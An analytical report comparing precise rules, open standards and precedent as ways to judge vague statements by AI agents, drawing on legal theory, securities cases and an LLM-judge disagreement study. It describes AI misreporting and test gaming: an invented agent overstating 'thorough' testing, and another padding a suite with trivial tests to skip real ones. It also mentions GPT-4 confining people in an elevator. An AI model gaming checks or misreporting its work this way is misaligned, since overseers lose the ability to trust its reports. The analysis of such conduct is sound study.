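# Rules, standards and precedent: law as a model for judging vague statements by AI systems

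## Vague statements by AI systems, and the legal distinction between rules and standards

AI systems now describe much of their own work in ordinary language. A coding agent, which is a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision, finishes a job and reports that the service is safe. Another model reads a company's contracts and reports that it found no material problems. People release the software or sign the deal based on these reports. But "safe" and "material" have no exact boundaries, so someone has to decide what the words require before a program can check whether the reports are true.

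Courts have long had to judge vague language, because statutes and contracts often use words like "reasonable" and "fair". A legislature can replace such a word with a precise rule or let judges work out its meaning case by case. Sometimes a court refuses to enforce a provision because it is too unclear to apply. It is an open question how much of this experience applies to statements by AI systems, and the answer depends first on what makes a statement vague.

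### Machine claims and borderline cases

In this report, a machine claim is a statement in ordinary language that an AI system produces and offers as true. Two examples are "The test run ended at 14:02" and "The service is safe". The second differs from the first because it uses a vague word, "safe". A word is vague when it has borderline cases, in which competent speakers who know the facts still cannot say whether it applies.

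A better test would settle some hard cases. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness*, the philosopher Roy Sorensen imagines a boy whom nobody can classify as obese or not obese just by looking. His mother can calculate his body mass index, which may settle the question. If it doesn't, she can try a weight-for-height chart. The boy is only a relative borderline case if some better test would give the answer. He is an absolute borderline case if no possible method of inquiry would, and then the difficulty is in the concept of obesity, not the measurement. Statements by AI systems raise both kinds of doubt. Running a program on February 29 can show whether it handles leap years, but no amount of testing will establish how many failures a service can have and still count as safe.

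Asking the speaker does not remove vagueness either, though it can remove ambiguity. "Child" can mean somebody's offspring or a young person, and a speaker can say which one he meant. He cannot make "child" mean anyone under eighteen just by saying that he meant this. Listeners would take him to be bending the word for a special purpose. Likewise, the operator of a coding agent can ask it which service it meant. But if the operator asks what it meant by "safe" and it replies "fewer than one failure in a thousand payments", it has made a new and more precise claim, and the original claim is as vague as before.

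Sorensen's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a ferry that is a borderline case of "seaworthy", a word close in meaning to "safe". An owner who concedes that the ferry is borderline also concedes that he does not know it to be seaworthy. By the same reasoning, an agent that flatly calls a borderline service safe claims more than it knows. Philosophers dispute how far this goes. Diana Raffman, whom Sorensen cites, found that a minority of fluent speakers will draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which gives some support to the view that nobody ever has to treat a case as borderline. This dispute need not be settled for practical purposes, because careful people can agree on every fact about a service and still disagree about whether to call it safe.

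### What a verifier can check

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an output by a procedure that its makers fixed in advance. Proof checkers are the purest example. In Lean, a programming language also used to write mathematical proofs, the user states a theorem in formal notation. The user or an AI model then builds a proof, usually with "tactics", commands that automate parts of the work. Each tactic produces a proof term, a formal object that spells out the reasoning. Finally, a small core program called the kernel checks the proof term, which according to the Lean manual is all the kernel does. The result does not depend on who wrote the proof or how they wrote it.

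Machine-checkable proof is very useful when the author is an AI system. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), the language's chief architect, described a general-purpose AI that converted the C compression library zlib into Lean, passed the library's tests and then proved the code correct for every possible input. A test suite covers only the inputs somebody thought of. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that an initially smooth fluid at rest can develop a singularity in finite time, which resolves the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. It posted a Lean version alongside the paper, and anyone can run the checker on it, so nobody has to trust the company about the mathematics (The Next Web, *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*).

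According to the Lean manual, Lean's checks are meaningful only if the formal statement matches the informal meaning that people intend it to have. The checker cannot establish that match. For high-risk uses, which in the manual include work by "unaligned AI", the Lean developers recommend that the user write the theorem statement separately, in a trusted environment, before comparing the proposed proof with it. The proof then counts only as a proof of the statement that the user wrote.

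The statement "the service is safe" doesn't give a verifier a precise question to check. An engineer could write one, such as whether every valid refund request leads to exactly one refund of the right amount, and a program could try to prove that the code has this property. But safety might also depend on many other properties, involving delays, leaked card numbers, or what happens when a bank's own system goes down. By choosing a property, the engineer decides what "safe" requires, and the verifier works out whether the code meets that requirement. Philosophers call such a precise stand-in for a vague word a precisification. As Sorensen explains, people judge precisifications by how simple and fruitful they are and how much of the existing usage they keep, not by whether they are true or false. Making that judgment is work for an adjudicator, meaning a person, panel or model that decides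 a disputed case by judgment and gives reasons.

### Content before or after the conduct

Lawyers divide the norms that adjudicators apply into rules and standards. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, uses the example of driving, where a limit of 65 miles per hour is a rule and a ban on driving faster than is reasonable is a standard. The most influential way to distinguish them, from Kaplow (1992) in *Rules Versus Standards*, is by timing: a norm is a rule to the extent that lawmakers give it content before people act, and a standard to the extent that someone gives it content afterwards. A driver can read the 65 mph limit on a sign, but a court decides what speed was reasonable on a wet road at dusk only after the drive.

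Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates two questions that are easy to confuse: how finely a law distinguishes between kinds of behavior, and when it does so. His 1992 article illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which lawmakers write down the outcome a standard would produce in every possible case and enact the list. The list is a rule with the same content and level of detail as the standard, and the two differ only in when the outcomes are worked out. Kaplow uses the distinction to compare costs, since rules typically cost more to write and standards more to apply.

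Clermont (2020), in *Rules, Standards, and Such*, argues that the timing test doesn't separate rules from standards cleanly, because before and after are matters of degree and a judge who applies a standard today may produce a rule for tomorrow. Some provisions also work differently in practice than their wording suggests. US federal procedure lets a party amend its pleadings "when justice so requires", which reads like a very open standard, yet early in a lawsuit judges grant the request so routinely that it works like a rule. The test for a court's power over an out-of-state defendant has the form of a checklist, but its items are about as subjective as legal provisions get. Most norms lie somewhere between the extremes, and their position can change as precedent turns a standard into a rule or accumulated exceptions turn a rule into a standard. Clermont prefers to define a rule as a list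 of yes-or-no conditions and a standard as a measurement on a scale.

These are fair objections to defining the distinction by timing. But timing is still the more useful test for claims by AI systems, because a verifier can use only content that someone supplied beforehand. An adjudicator has to decide whatever people leave open until afterwards.

### The recurring arguments for each form

Much of the argument over rules and standards predates Kaplow's economic analysis. Kennedy (1976), in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, organized it around "formal realizability", a term he took from the nineteenth-century German jurist Rudolf von Ihering. A directive is formally realizable to the degree that an official need only recognize some easily distinguishable facts and respond in a set way. Ihering's example is a rule that makes legal capacity depend on age alone. A standard such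 as good faith or due care refers directly to one of the law's aims, so the judge has to find the facts and then assess them against that aim.

Rules leave officials less room to pass off bias or corruption as judgment, and they let people know in advance how the law will treat them. But rules also get some individual cases wrong. Suppose the law sets adulthood at 21 because immature people lack the faculty of free will. The rule will then treat some 19-year-olds who have that faculty as minors, and some 30-year-olds who lack it as adults. Kennedy says harshly that such a rule requires officials to be arbitrary, rather than merely permitting it. Lawmakers who choose the rule have concluded that judges would do worse if they applied "free will" directly to each case.

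A precise rule lets someone who wants to evade it "walk the line", staying within its wording while defeating its purpose. For example, an agent that must run 90 percent of its tests can skip the inconvenient 10 percent. A standard leaves the evader unsure how much he can get away with, which may keep him honest. Defenders of rules reply that uncertainty also deters people from conduct that everyone wants, and that a mild but almost certain penalty deters more than a threat that may never materialize. They add that a clear rule lets potential victims know to protect themselves.

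*Rules and Standards* (Schlag, 1985), in the passages that Clermont quotes, treats every legal directive as an "if this, then that", with a trigger and a response. A typical rule has a hard, factual trigger and a hard response, while a typical standard has an evaluative trigger and a response that leaves room for adjustment. A directive can also mix the two. "If any refund test fails, take appropriate care" has a hard trigger and a soft response, and "if a problem is material, block the release" has a soft trigger and a hard response. Schlag also suspected that much legal debate might amount to reciting "canned" arguments for rules and for standards. That suspicion is relevant here because Kennedy's arguments fit almost any norm, so they cannot by themselves show which form suits the word "material". Kennedy also observes that lawyers disagree, and change their minds over time, about which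 words are factual enough to support a rule. For example, one antitrust writer thought "competition" yielded precise answers, while another thought it was no more than a standard.

### Vehicles in the park

Even a norm that looks like a rule has doubtful cases. In the standard example, from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), a rule forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart argued that general words need a core of settled cases, or people could not communicate at all, and that around this core lies a "penumbra" of debatable ones. Facts do not come already classified, so "someone must take the responsibility of deciding". Logic cannot settle the matter, because the doubt is over whether the case falls under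 the premise. Hart did not conclude that such decisions are irrational, only that whatever makes one better than another is something other than deduction, which is what Lean's kernel checks.

In his later book *The Concept of Law*, Hart called this feature of language "open texture". General terms work smoothly in most ordinary cases but are indeterminate in others. *Imperfect rules* (Twining and Miers, 2010) reproduces a passage in which he adds that a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance would not be desirable even as an ideal. Clermont quotes his two reasons, which are that people are relatively ignorant of fact and that their aims are relatively indeterminate. The council that banned vehicles from the park did not foresee electric toy cars, and it had never had to decide how much quiet it would give up for the children who like them.

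The core of clear cases may be less secure than Hart's picture suggests. His critic Lon Fuller asked about a group of patriots who want to put a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial (recounted in Schauer 2008). The truck is a vehicle in ordinary English. Fuller used the example to argue against the idea that the ordinary meaning of single words settles even the clear cases. If he was right, whoever applies the rule sometimes has to consider its purpose even when the wording seems clear, and a purely mechanical check could go wrong there too.

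### The payment service

In an invented case, a company asks a coding agent to test its payment service before release. The agent runs 360 of the 400 tests in the suite, and 4 fail, all on refunds in one little-used currency. It then reports, "I tested the payment service thoroughly and found no material problems."

The dispute is over the words "thoroughly" and "material", not the numbers, which a verifier could easily confirm from the log. The same check would have exposed a false claim to have run all 400 tests. Running ninety percent of the suite may sound thorough to one reader, while another will want to know what the missing forty tests cover. Four failures in 360 is only about 1.1 percent, but all four affect refunds in the same currency, so they matter to a customer waiting for one even though the other 356 tests passed. In US securities law, a fact is material if it is important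 enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. A similar test based on the company's engineers would not settle the question, because some sensible engineers would have held the release for those four failures and others would have shipped and fixed them the following week. A breakdown of ordinary card payments would be in the core of "material problem" and a misspelled log message would be well outside it, but the refund failures are in the penumbra.

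There are at least four approaches to deciding whether the agent's report was true. The company could write rules that settle beforehand what share of the tests makes testing thorough and which failures are material, and a verifier would compare the report with those thresholds. It could instead leave those words open and have an adjudicating body decide case by case, building up precedents, which are past decisions that later adjudicators must either follow or "distinguish" by naming a relevant difference in the new case. A more skeptical approach is to refuse to judge the report until the agent restates it in checkable terms. This borrows from the US constitutional doctrine of "void for vagueness", under which courts strike down laws too unclear to guide people or restrain officials. Finally, a model judge, a language model that decides cases or grades outputs, could apply the standard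 itself. *Law Informs Code* (Nay, 2023) lends support to this approach by proposing that AI systems learn how to apply legal standards from the data that legal processes generate.

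## The case for precise rules and a mechanical check

People who favor precise rules would have the company define "thoroughly" and "material" before the agent starts work on the payment service. They accept in advance that the definitions will sometimes give a silly answer. Their reasons come mostly from legal theory, where judges and scholars have long argued over the same tradeoff.

### Scalia's argument

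Antonin Scalia, then a justice of the US Supreme Court, gave a well-known statement of the view in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Rules* (1989), which discusses law made by courts rather than statutes. A high court, whose test lower courts follow, can announce a general rule, or it can decide only on the facts before it and leave later judges free. Under the second method, a court might hold that nine facts are enough for the plaintiff to win and leave open whether eight would be. Scalia had admired this method as a law student. He still conceded its main advantage, which is that it avoids applying a general rule to the few cases the rule doesn't fit, but he had come to think its disadvantages were greater.

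One problem with weighing factors case by case is that the results can look unequal. Scalia observed that children will accept a ban on afternoon television, but not one that lets their brother watch. A court that decides two similar cases differently has to show people the difference, and "that case had nine factors and this one has ten" persuades few of them. Another problem is uncertainty. People need to be able to find out what the law demands, so Scalia thought that sometimes "even a bad rule is better than no rule at all".

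He also thought rules improve judges. A judge who announces a rule constrains himself, because critics can see when he departs from it. If he decides "on balance", he can go the other way next time and nobody can prove he was inconsistent. A rule also helps him defend an unpopular decision, such as freeing a hated defendant.

Most of this carries over to a company that reviews its agents' reports. Under a precise rule, two agents that each run 360 of 400 tests get the same verdict. An engineer who holds up a release that the sales team has already promised can point to a number that was set beforehand. The point about self-restraint may matter most, since the company usually wants the report to be true. If it decides what "material" means after seeing the failures, it will be tempted to choose a meaning that lets it ship.

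Scalia preferred rules, but he agreed with Aristotle that personal judgment should govern where nobody can frame a general rule. Lawson and Calabresi (2014), in *The Rule of Law as a Law of Law*, reply that even this moderate preference fits the US Constitution badly, because the text prescribes standards in many places, including the power to make "necessary and proper" laws. This objection applies to American judges but not to a company, which can write its norms in whatever form it likes.

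### Following a rule to the wrong answer

Most rules have a justification, and Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, explains how following a rule differs from acting on its justification. Lawmakers set the driving age at sixteen because they want responsible drivers, but this limit, like the age of adulthood, is wrong for some people. An official who meets a responsible fifteen-year-old could decide by the rule's purpose and let her drive. Schauer calls this particularistic decision-making, and it turns the rule into a rule of thumb. Only an official who refuses because she is fifteen is following a rule in Schauer's sense. The generalization is then "entrenched", meaning that it gives officials a reason to act even when its purpose favors a different decision. A sentence is therefore a rule only if people treat it as one, and the same sentence can be a rule in one office but not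 in another.

An official who departs from a rule whenever it gives the wrong result has to work out the right result every time, so the rule saves him no work. Suppose the company's thresholds misjudge four reports in a hundred, while engineers who judged each report from scratch would misjudge seven. An engineer who is sure she has found one of the four will want to overrule the threshold. But if engineers may overrule it whenever they feel sure, they will also overrule it in some of the 96 cases it got right, and the error rate will climb back toward seven in a hundred. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* describes the same difficulty for drivers. A rational driver who knows that a rule is only a rough calculation of how to travel safely has to make his own assessment, and this brings back the errors the rule was meant to prevent.

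A verifier avoids part of this problem because a program that compares 359 with 360 does not judge whether the missing test matters. But whoever can switch the program off may still be tempted to overlook the missing test.

Schauer describes a middle course, in which an official makes the best decision in each case but counts the value of having a rule as one consideration. An engineer following this approach would override the 90 percent threshold only when the error looked bad enough to justify weakening the threshold for everybody. Schauer regards all these approaches as points on a continuum, and he thinks that rules in familiar legal systems have presumptive but not conclusive force. His position therefore supports the mechanical check less strongly than Scalia's does.

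He also thinks that people often overstate the arguments from certainty and predictability. He puts more weight on rules as a way to allocate power, which is also a theme of his book, *Playing by the Rules*. In the article's example, a police officer who must ticket anyone driving above 55 miles per hour decides only how fast a car was going. If her instructions are to "ensure safe driving", she also decides what speed is unlawful. Without a definition of "thoroughly", the agent that writes the report similarly decides what the word requires, at least until somebody objects. A threshold gives that decision to whoever wrote the threshold. For reports by AI systems, this is arguably a better reason for rules than predictability, because the system that did the work is also describing it.

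### What each form costs

Kaplow supplies the economic argument. Stripped to the costs of writing a norm and applying it, his comparison is:

total cost = cost of writing + (number of uses × cost per use)

Suppose the company spends $200,000 on writing rules for its agents' reports, and each check then costs one cent of computing. A loosely worded standard costs $10,000 to write, but each judgment takes $2 of somebody's time. After *n* claims, the rules have cost 200,000 + 0.01*n* dollars and the standard 10,000 + 2*n*. The totals are equal at about 95,500 claims, and beyond that the rules are cheaper. At 10,000 claims, the standard costs $30,000 and the rules $200,100. At a million, the standard costs $2,010,000 and the rules $210,000. Agents that make 3,000 claims a day would pass the break-even point in about a month.

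Korobkin also favors rules for disputes that come up often. Whoever writes a rule decides once which facts lead to which outcome, while adjudicators applying a standard must decide this in each case, unless their earlier decisions become a rule. Kaplow also considers the effort people spend working out their obligations before they act, and he argues that they are more likely to comply when this is easy. This further supports the rule, since an agent can count its tests partway through the job.

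The break-even point depends heavily on the invented prices. If a model judge decides each case for five cents instead of $2, it rises from 95,500 claims to 4.75 million. It also depends on how often the rules have to be rewritten as circumstances change. In Korobkin's example, a safety device is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap enough the next. A standard that requires cost-justified precautions gives the right answer in both years, while a rule has to be rewritten. If the company has to spend another $100,000 on its rules in each of the following four years, it needs about 296,500 claims over the five years to break even.

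Errors can reverse the result. Suppose each wrong verdict costs the company $100, and the rule is wrong 3 percent of the time, while human judges applying the standard are wrong 1 percent of the time. Errors then add $3 per claim under the rule and $1 under the standard. The running costs per claim become $3.01 and $3.00, so the rule remains more expensive however many claims there are. High volume favors a rule only if its extra errors cost less than it saves on judgment.

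Kaplow assumed that everyone knows what compliance costs. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) drops that assumption. In its main example, a regulator must set one capital requirement for all banks, but only each bank knows how expensive high capital would be for it. The public benefit of high capital is greater than a low-cost bank's expense but smaller than a high-cost bank's, so the right requirement depends on costs the regulator cannot see. With a rule, it has to guess. Under a standard such as "take due care", it can first watch what the banks do and infer their costs, though banks that guess wrong then have to pay for adjustments. If adjusting is expensive, a single dominant bank can also exploit the standard by deliberately choosing low capital, because the regulator will not find it worthwhile to insist on more.

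Both effects could occur with AI agents. Rerunning forty skipped tests usually takes little effort, so a company loses little by deciding afterwards what was required. But if a few developers' models write most of the reports, their habitual use of "thoroughly" could shape what everyone expects the word to mean, much as the dominant bank shapes the capital requirement.

### How far model judges disagree

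These comparisons assume that someone can apply the vague standard consistently, which is doubtful when the judge is a language model. In one example, GPT-4 played an elevator operator bound by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human being come to harm. It shut a couple inside because of a reported lockdown against a deadly virus. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) uses the episode to introduce a large measurement of how much models disagree about vaguely worded rules.

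They rephrased 56 principles from the constitution that Anthropic published in 2023, a list in ordinary language for training its Claude models, as requirements such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." The judges were five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. The cases came from a test set of 5,000 real conversations between users and chatbots. For each judgment, a model received one rule, a user's message and the chatbot's response, and answered yes or no to whether the response complied.

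The measure of disagreement was Shannon entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of judges who give each answer. If all five judges agree, the entropy is 0. A four-to-one split gives 0.72, and a three-to-two split gives 0.97, close to the maximum of 1.

To save computing, He and colleagues judged all 56 rules on only 1,000 of the conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half of these conversations. The judges disagreed most often about a rule that the response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", along with fair treatment and protection against discrimination, which divided them in 94 percent of conversations. Even the rules they disagreed about least, on torture and on freedom of thought, divided them in 24 and 21 percent.

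That is a lot of disagreement, but vagueness probably doesn't cause all of it. Judges might also disagree because a rule doesn't apply to the answer. For example, if a rule is about equality and the answer is a bread recipe, one judge might fail the recipe for not mentioning equality, while another might pass it because nothing in it violates the rule. All five judges were also mid-sized models from 2024 and 2025, well behind today's best, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

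He and colleagues then gave the judges twelve interpretive strategies based on methods that courts use for statutes. Under the "narrow" strategy, the judge keeps to the ordinary meaning of the words and ignores their purpose, while under the "broad" one, the judge considers what a reasonable designer wanted the rule to achieve. The other ten are adapted from maxims in *Reading Law*, a treatise that Scalia later wrote with Bryan Garner. Three of these are "omitted case" (do not stretch a rule to matters it does not address), "negative implication" (treat a list as complete) and "surplus meaning" (give every word some effect). The remaining seven are to use everyday meanings, read general terms broadly, follow normal grammar, read the rule as a whole, give a repeated word one meaning, reconcile conflicting parts, and prefer a specific instruction to a general one.

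For the five rules that had divided the judges most, He and colleagues ran the full 5,000 conversations once without a strategy and once with each of the twelve. A shared strategy usually helped. Average entropy on the equality rule fell from 0.81 to 0.55 under negative implication, and on a rule requiring "caution and conservative judgment" it fell from 0.56 to 0.42 when the judges tried to reconcile the rule's parts. But no strategy worked best for every rule. On a rule about preferring human control, entropy fell from 0.64 to 0.43 under negative implication but rose slightly to 0.67 under omitted case. Someone therefore has to choose a strategy for each rule, and considerable disagreement remains even with the best one. Without instructions, all five models leaned toward the broad, purpose-driven reading, the opposite of what an advocate of mechanical rules would want.

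### Rewriting a rule until its readings agree

The other remedy that He and colleagues tested is closer to the position of this section. They changed the rule and left the interpreters alone. Their objective is

*C*\* = arg min over *C* of [ max over *s* of *D*(*C*, *s*) + λΩ(*C*) ]

Here *C* is a candidate set of rules, *s* is a scenario, and *D* is the entropy among reasonable interpreters who apply those rules to that scenario. For each candidate, the formula picks out the scenario that causes the most disagreement. The best candidate is the one with the least disagreement in its worst scenario. The last term, Ω, penalizes undesirable rewrites, such as very long ones or ones that stray far from the original, and λ sets the penalty's weight. The experiments used an easier version that handles one rule at a time and averages disagreement over a set of hard scenarios instead of using the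 worst case.

A single model, Qwen2.5-32B, simulated twelve interpreters by judging conversations under each of the twelve strategies. He and colleagues chose the five rules on which these twelve readings differed most. For each rule, they collected conversations with an entropy of at least 0.9, meaning at least four of the twelve readings dissented. A smaller model then rewrote the rule in one of two ways. In the first, it saw three of these conversations and produced ten rewrites per round. The rewrite with the least disagreement went into the next round, and the process stopped after ten rounds or once the gain became negligible. In the second, the rewriting model was trained by reinforcement learning, with 80 percent of the reward for agreement among the readings and 20 percent for staying close to the original text.

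The table gives the best rewrites, shortened, with their average entropy over the 5,000 test conversations.

| Original: the response must... | Rewrite: the response must... | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| discourage and oppose torture | not promote or condone torture | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| respect everyone's privacy | not infringe upon anyone's privacy | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| respect the right to freedom of thought | not contain content that violates that right | 0.317 | 0.051 |
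| minimize overall threats to humanity | prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| minimize long-term risks for humanity | prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement nearly vanished after small changes of wording. Seven people compared the rewrites with the originals, and a majority found no substantial shift in meaning for these five. But the torture rule did change, because the original requires a response to speak against torture, while the rewrite only forbids endorsing it. A bread recipe fails the original on a strict reading and plainly passes the rewrite, which probably explains much of the new agreement.

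The first method's rewrites satisfied a majority of the seven reviewers on only one rule out of five. It turned the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a requirement that every response include an original song or rhyme promoting positive behavior. Judges will rarely disagree about whether a response contains a song, but the new rule no longer addressed risk, and it took people to notice this. He et al. warn that consistency does not guarantee what the rulemaker intended, and they call for human review at the end.

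In their figures, the equality rule divided the five models most but was the most stable of all 56 rules when one model read it in twelve ways. The five models mostly agreed about the rules on torture and freedom of thought, but the twelve readings did not. Disagreement between models evidently differs from disagreement between reading methods, and the rewriting experiment showed a reduction only in the second. Its near-zero scores mean that one model reaches the same verdict under twelve instructions, but five different models might still disagree.

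The experiment supports the claim that better drafting makes vague rules more consistent. It doesn't provide a mechanical check, because applying "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks" still requires judgment, and a verifier needs something like a count.

### A rule for "thoroughly"

For the payment service, the company might define thorough testing as running at least 90 percent of the suite. The agent ran 360 of the 400 tests, exactly 90 percent, so its claim to have tested thoroughly is true. If it had run 359, the claim would have been false. Under an entrenched rule, in Schauer's sense, both results hold even if the 40 tests missing in the first case cover card payments and the 41 missing in the second cover the color of a button.

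"Material" is harder to define. The agent's failure rate was about 1.1 percent, so the report is false if a rate above 1 percent counts as a material problem, but true if the threshold is 2 percent. Neither threshold accounts for the customers waiting for refunds. Under a more sensible rule, a problem would be material if any test of charging or refunding money failed, and the report would be false regardless of the percentage. Most of the $200,000 in the cost comparison would be spent on choosing among definitions like these.

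The company also has to publish its definitions alongside the reports. Otherwise, a customer who doesn't know the 90 percent rule will take "thoroughly" in its ordinary sense and misunderstand what the verifier's approval means.

### Too much, too little, and compliance in letter only

Lawyers call a rule overinclusive when it catches conduct that its purpose would allow, and underinclusive when it misses conduct that its purpose would forbid. Korobkin's example of an overinclusive rule requires every manufacturer to install a certain safety device, even those whose designs make the device useless. His example of an underinclusive rule is a town's ban on noise above 100 decibels at night, which allows a reveler to play his stereo at 99 decibels beside an open window, six inches from a neighbor who is trying to sleep. The ban can even make things worse if people who want noise start making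 as much as the limit allows.

An agent that aims at the threshold could do better than the reveler, because it may be able to change what the rule measures. If it adds 100 trivial tests to the suite of 400, the 90 percent threshold rises from 360 tests to 450. The agent can then run the 100 trivial tests and 350 of the real ones, which lets it skip 50 real tests instead of 40, and the verifier would still find no violation.

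Tax law is the classic legal example, because it has many exact definitions and some people are paid to find ways around them. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court considered a taxpayer whose company owned shares that she wanted to sell. If the company had transferred them directly to her, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she created a second company, had the first transfer the shares to it as part of a corporate "reorganization", and dissolved the new company within days. Each step fitted the wording of the statute, but the Court held that this was not a reorganization as Congress meant the word, since it had no business purpose. In 2010 Congress added to the tax code a related test of whether a transaction has any substance apart from its tax effects. So even tax law, which relies heavily on precise rules, also uses a standard for people who comply only with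 the letter of those rules. A verifier cannot apply such a standard, because it cannot determine what the extra 100 tests were for. Kotowski and colleagues assume perfect enforcement in their model and leave out such avoidance, so their comparison probably understates the drawbacks of rules.

Defenders of rules can reasonably reply that the company can patch the rule, either by measuring the 90 percent against the test suite as it stood before the job began or by randomly choosing which tests the agent may skip. Such patches work until someone finds the next gap, and each one makes the rule more work to write.

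A better reply, I think it fair to say on Korobkin's evidence, concerns the price of being too strict.

Korobkin mentions a ban on leaving any garbage in a park. The ban is overinclusive, because some garbage would rot harmlessly, but picnickers lose little by taking everything home. Similarly, running the last 40 of 400 tests may take the agent a few minutes. When compliance takes so little effort, the company can require all the tests without having to decide which ones matter. A precise rule like this works for tests and logs, but less well for an open-ended word like "safe".

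Defenders also point out that people misapply standards. Someone who judges the report after customers have lost money will tend to overestimate how foreseeable the loss was (hindsight bias). People also read unclear facts in their own favor. In experiments that Korobkin describes, subjects played the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit, and each side thought that the same facts favored it. The company that sold the agent and the company that lost the refunds would probably each interpret "material" in its own favor too. A threshold fixed beforehand is much less exposed to either bias, and mistakes in applying a rule are easier to spot and correct.

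A company could also let people override the verifier in one direction only. Schauer notes that admitting a guide dog to a restaurant despite a "no dogs" rule seems a smaller use of power than extending the rule to bears and pigs, but that this intuition depends on which official errors one thinks are worse. For a release that could lose customers' money, wrongly approving it is usually the worse error. The company might therefore allow an engineer to hold back a release that the verifier has passed, but never to approve one that it has rejected. This makes decisions somewhat less predictable and again requires a person to decide what "material" means.

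### What is left for a named evaluator

In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that courts answer questions about AI agents too slowly, and that the law must be "stated in a form to which the conduct of AI agents can conform". Their proposal for machine-readable law would register each AI system, tie it to an identifiable legal person, and attach "smart legal instruments", such as contracts, that software evaluates while the agent acts. The design separates deterministic clauses, which always give the same result on the same inputs, from semantic evaluation, which deals with meaning. The instruments can also bring in the legislation and court decisions that apply at the time, which can reintroduce vagueness even if the contract itself avoids it. Blycha and colleagues list drafting among the limits of their architecture.

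A contract for the payment service could use the same division. Its deterministic clauses might require that the agent run at least 90 percent of a test suite frozen before the job, and that no test of charging or refunding money fail. A program can check both, and the four refund failures would have violated the second. A further clause might require that there be "no other material problem". The parties cannot list in advance everything this covers, but they can name the engineer, outside firm or model that will decide, and set a deadline for the decision. Suppose every refund test passes, but each payment takes nine seconds. No deterministic clause covers delay, so the named evaluator must decide whether that is a material problem.

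## The case for an adjudicating body that applies open standards

The evaluator who has to decide whether a nine-second payment is a material problem has no written threshold to apply. Supporters of open standards consider this normal and would leave all such disputes to an adjudicating body. Their best evidence is that US courts have treated the word "material" this way for half a century.

### What a reasonable shareholder would want to know

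US securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about material facts but leaves judges to decide which facts are material. The leading test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34 percent of TSC, and five of National's nominees sat on TSC's ten-member board. The board agreed to sell TSC's assets to National, and the two companies sent TSC's shareholders a document recommending the deal. A shareholder sued, arguing that the document left out material facts.

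The appeals court had counted as material every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers who feared lawsuits would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". It instead required a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote. A fact can meet this test without changing the vote, as long as it would have real significance in the shareholder's thinking or, in the Court's other wording, significantly alter the "total mix" of information available.

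One omitted fact was that National's president chaired TSC's board. But the document did identify him as National's president and a TSC director, and it disclosed the 34 percent stake and the five nominees. The Court therefore thought reasonable people could disagree about whether the omission was important, and it left the question for trial. It added that hiding the stake and the nominees would clearly have been misleading. This gave later judges a clear case and a doubtful one along with the test. It also told them that the judge or jury who hears the evidence decides doubtful cases, because those cases require "delicate assessments" of what a reasonable shareholder would infer from the evidence.

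### Why the judges declined a number

Merger talks are harder to judge because they often come to nothing. Basic Incorporated began discussing a merger with Combustion Engineering in 1976. Over the next two years, it publicly denied three times that it was negotiating or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 it accepted an offer of $46 a share, and people who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued for a "bright line", a rule under which one easily identified fact settles the matter. Under this rule, talks would become material only when the two sides agreed in principle on the price and structure of the deal.

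In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a rule that merger talks become material only once the companies agree on price and structure. It conceded that a bright line is easier to follow, but nobody had explained why investors would begin to care only at that stage. For events that might not happen, it adopted a lower court's approach of weighing an event's probability against its magnitude for the company. Being bought is the most important thing that can happen to a small company, so talks can be material even if they will probably fail. In a hypothetical example, a 10 percent chance of a merger that would raise the share price by half is worth 5 percent of the price, while a 90 percent chance of a contract that would raise it by 1 percent is worth only 0.9 percent.

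The Court gave examples of relevant evidence and did not ask anyone to do this multiplication. Board resolutions, instructions to investment bankers and actual negotiations bear on probability, while the size of the companies and the premium over the market price bear on magnitude. No single item short of closing the deal had to be necessary or sufficient for materiality. A footnote quotes an advisory committee that told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, that nobody could translate materiality into a numerical formula. Scalia, who published his defense of rules the following year, took no part in the case.

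The appeals court had held that the talks became material simply because Basic denied them. The Supreme Court rejected this rule too, because a false statement about an insignificant fact does not mislead investors about anything that matters. By the same reasoning, nobody has grounds for complaint when an agent misreports the minute a test began, unless the minute was important.

Many companies and auditors assumed that an error below 5 percent was immaterial. In *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), the SEC's staff considered a company whose errors had overstated its profit by 4 percent, or two cents a share. The staff accepted the 5 percent figure as a first step but said the company could not rely on it alone. The company had earned about 50 cents a share and reported 52. If analysts had expected 51, the error would have hidden the company's failure to meet their forecast.

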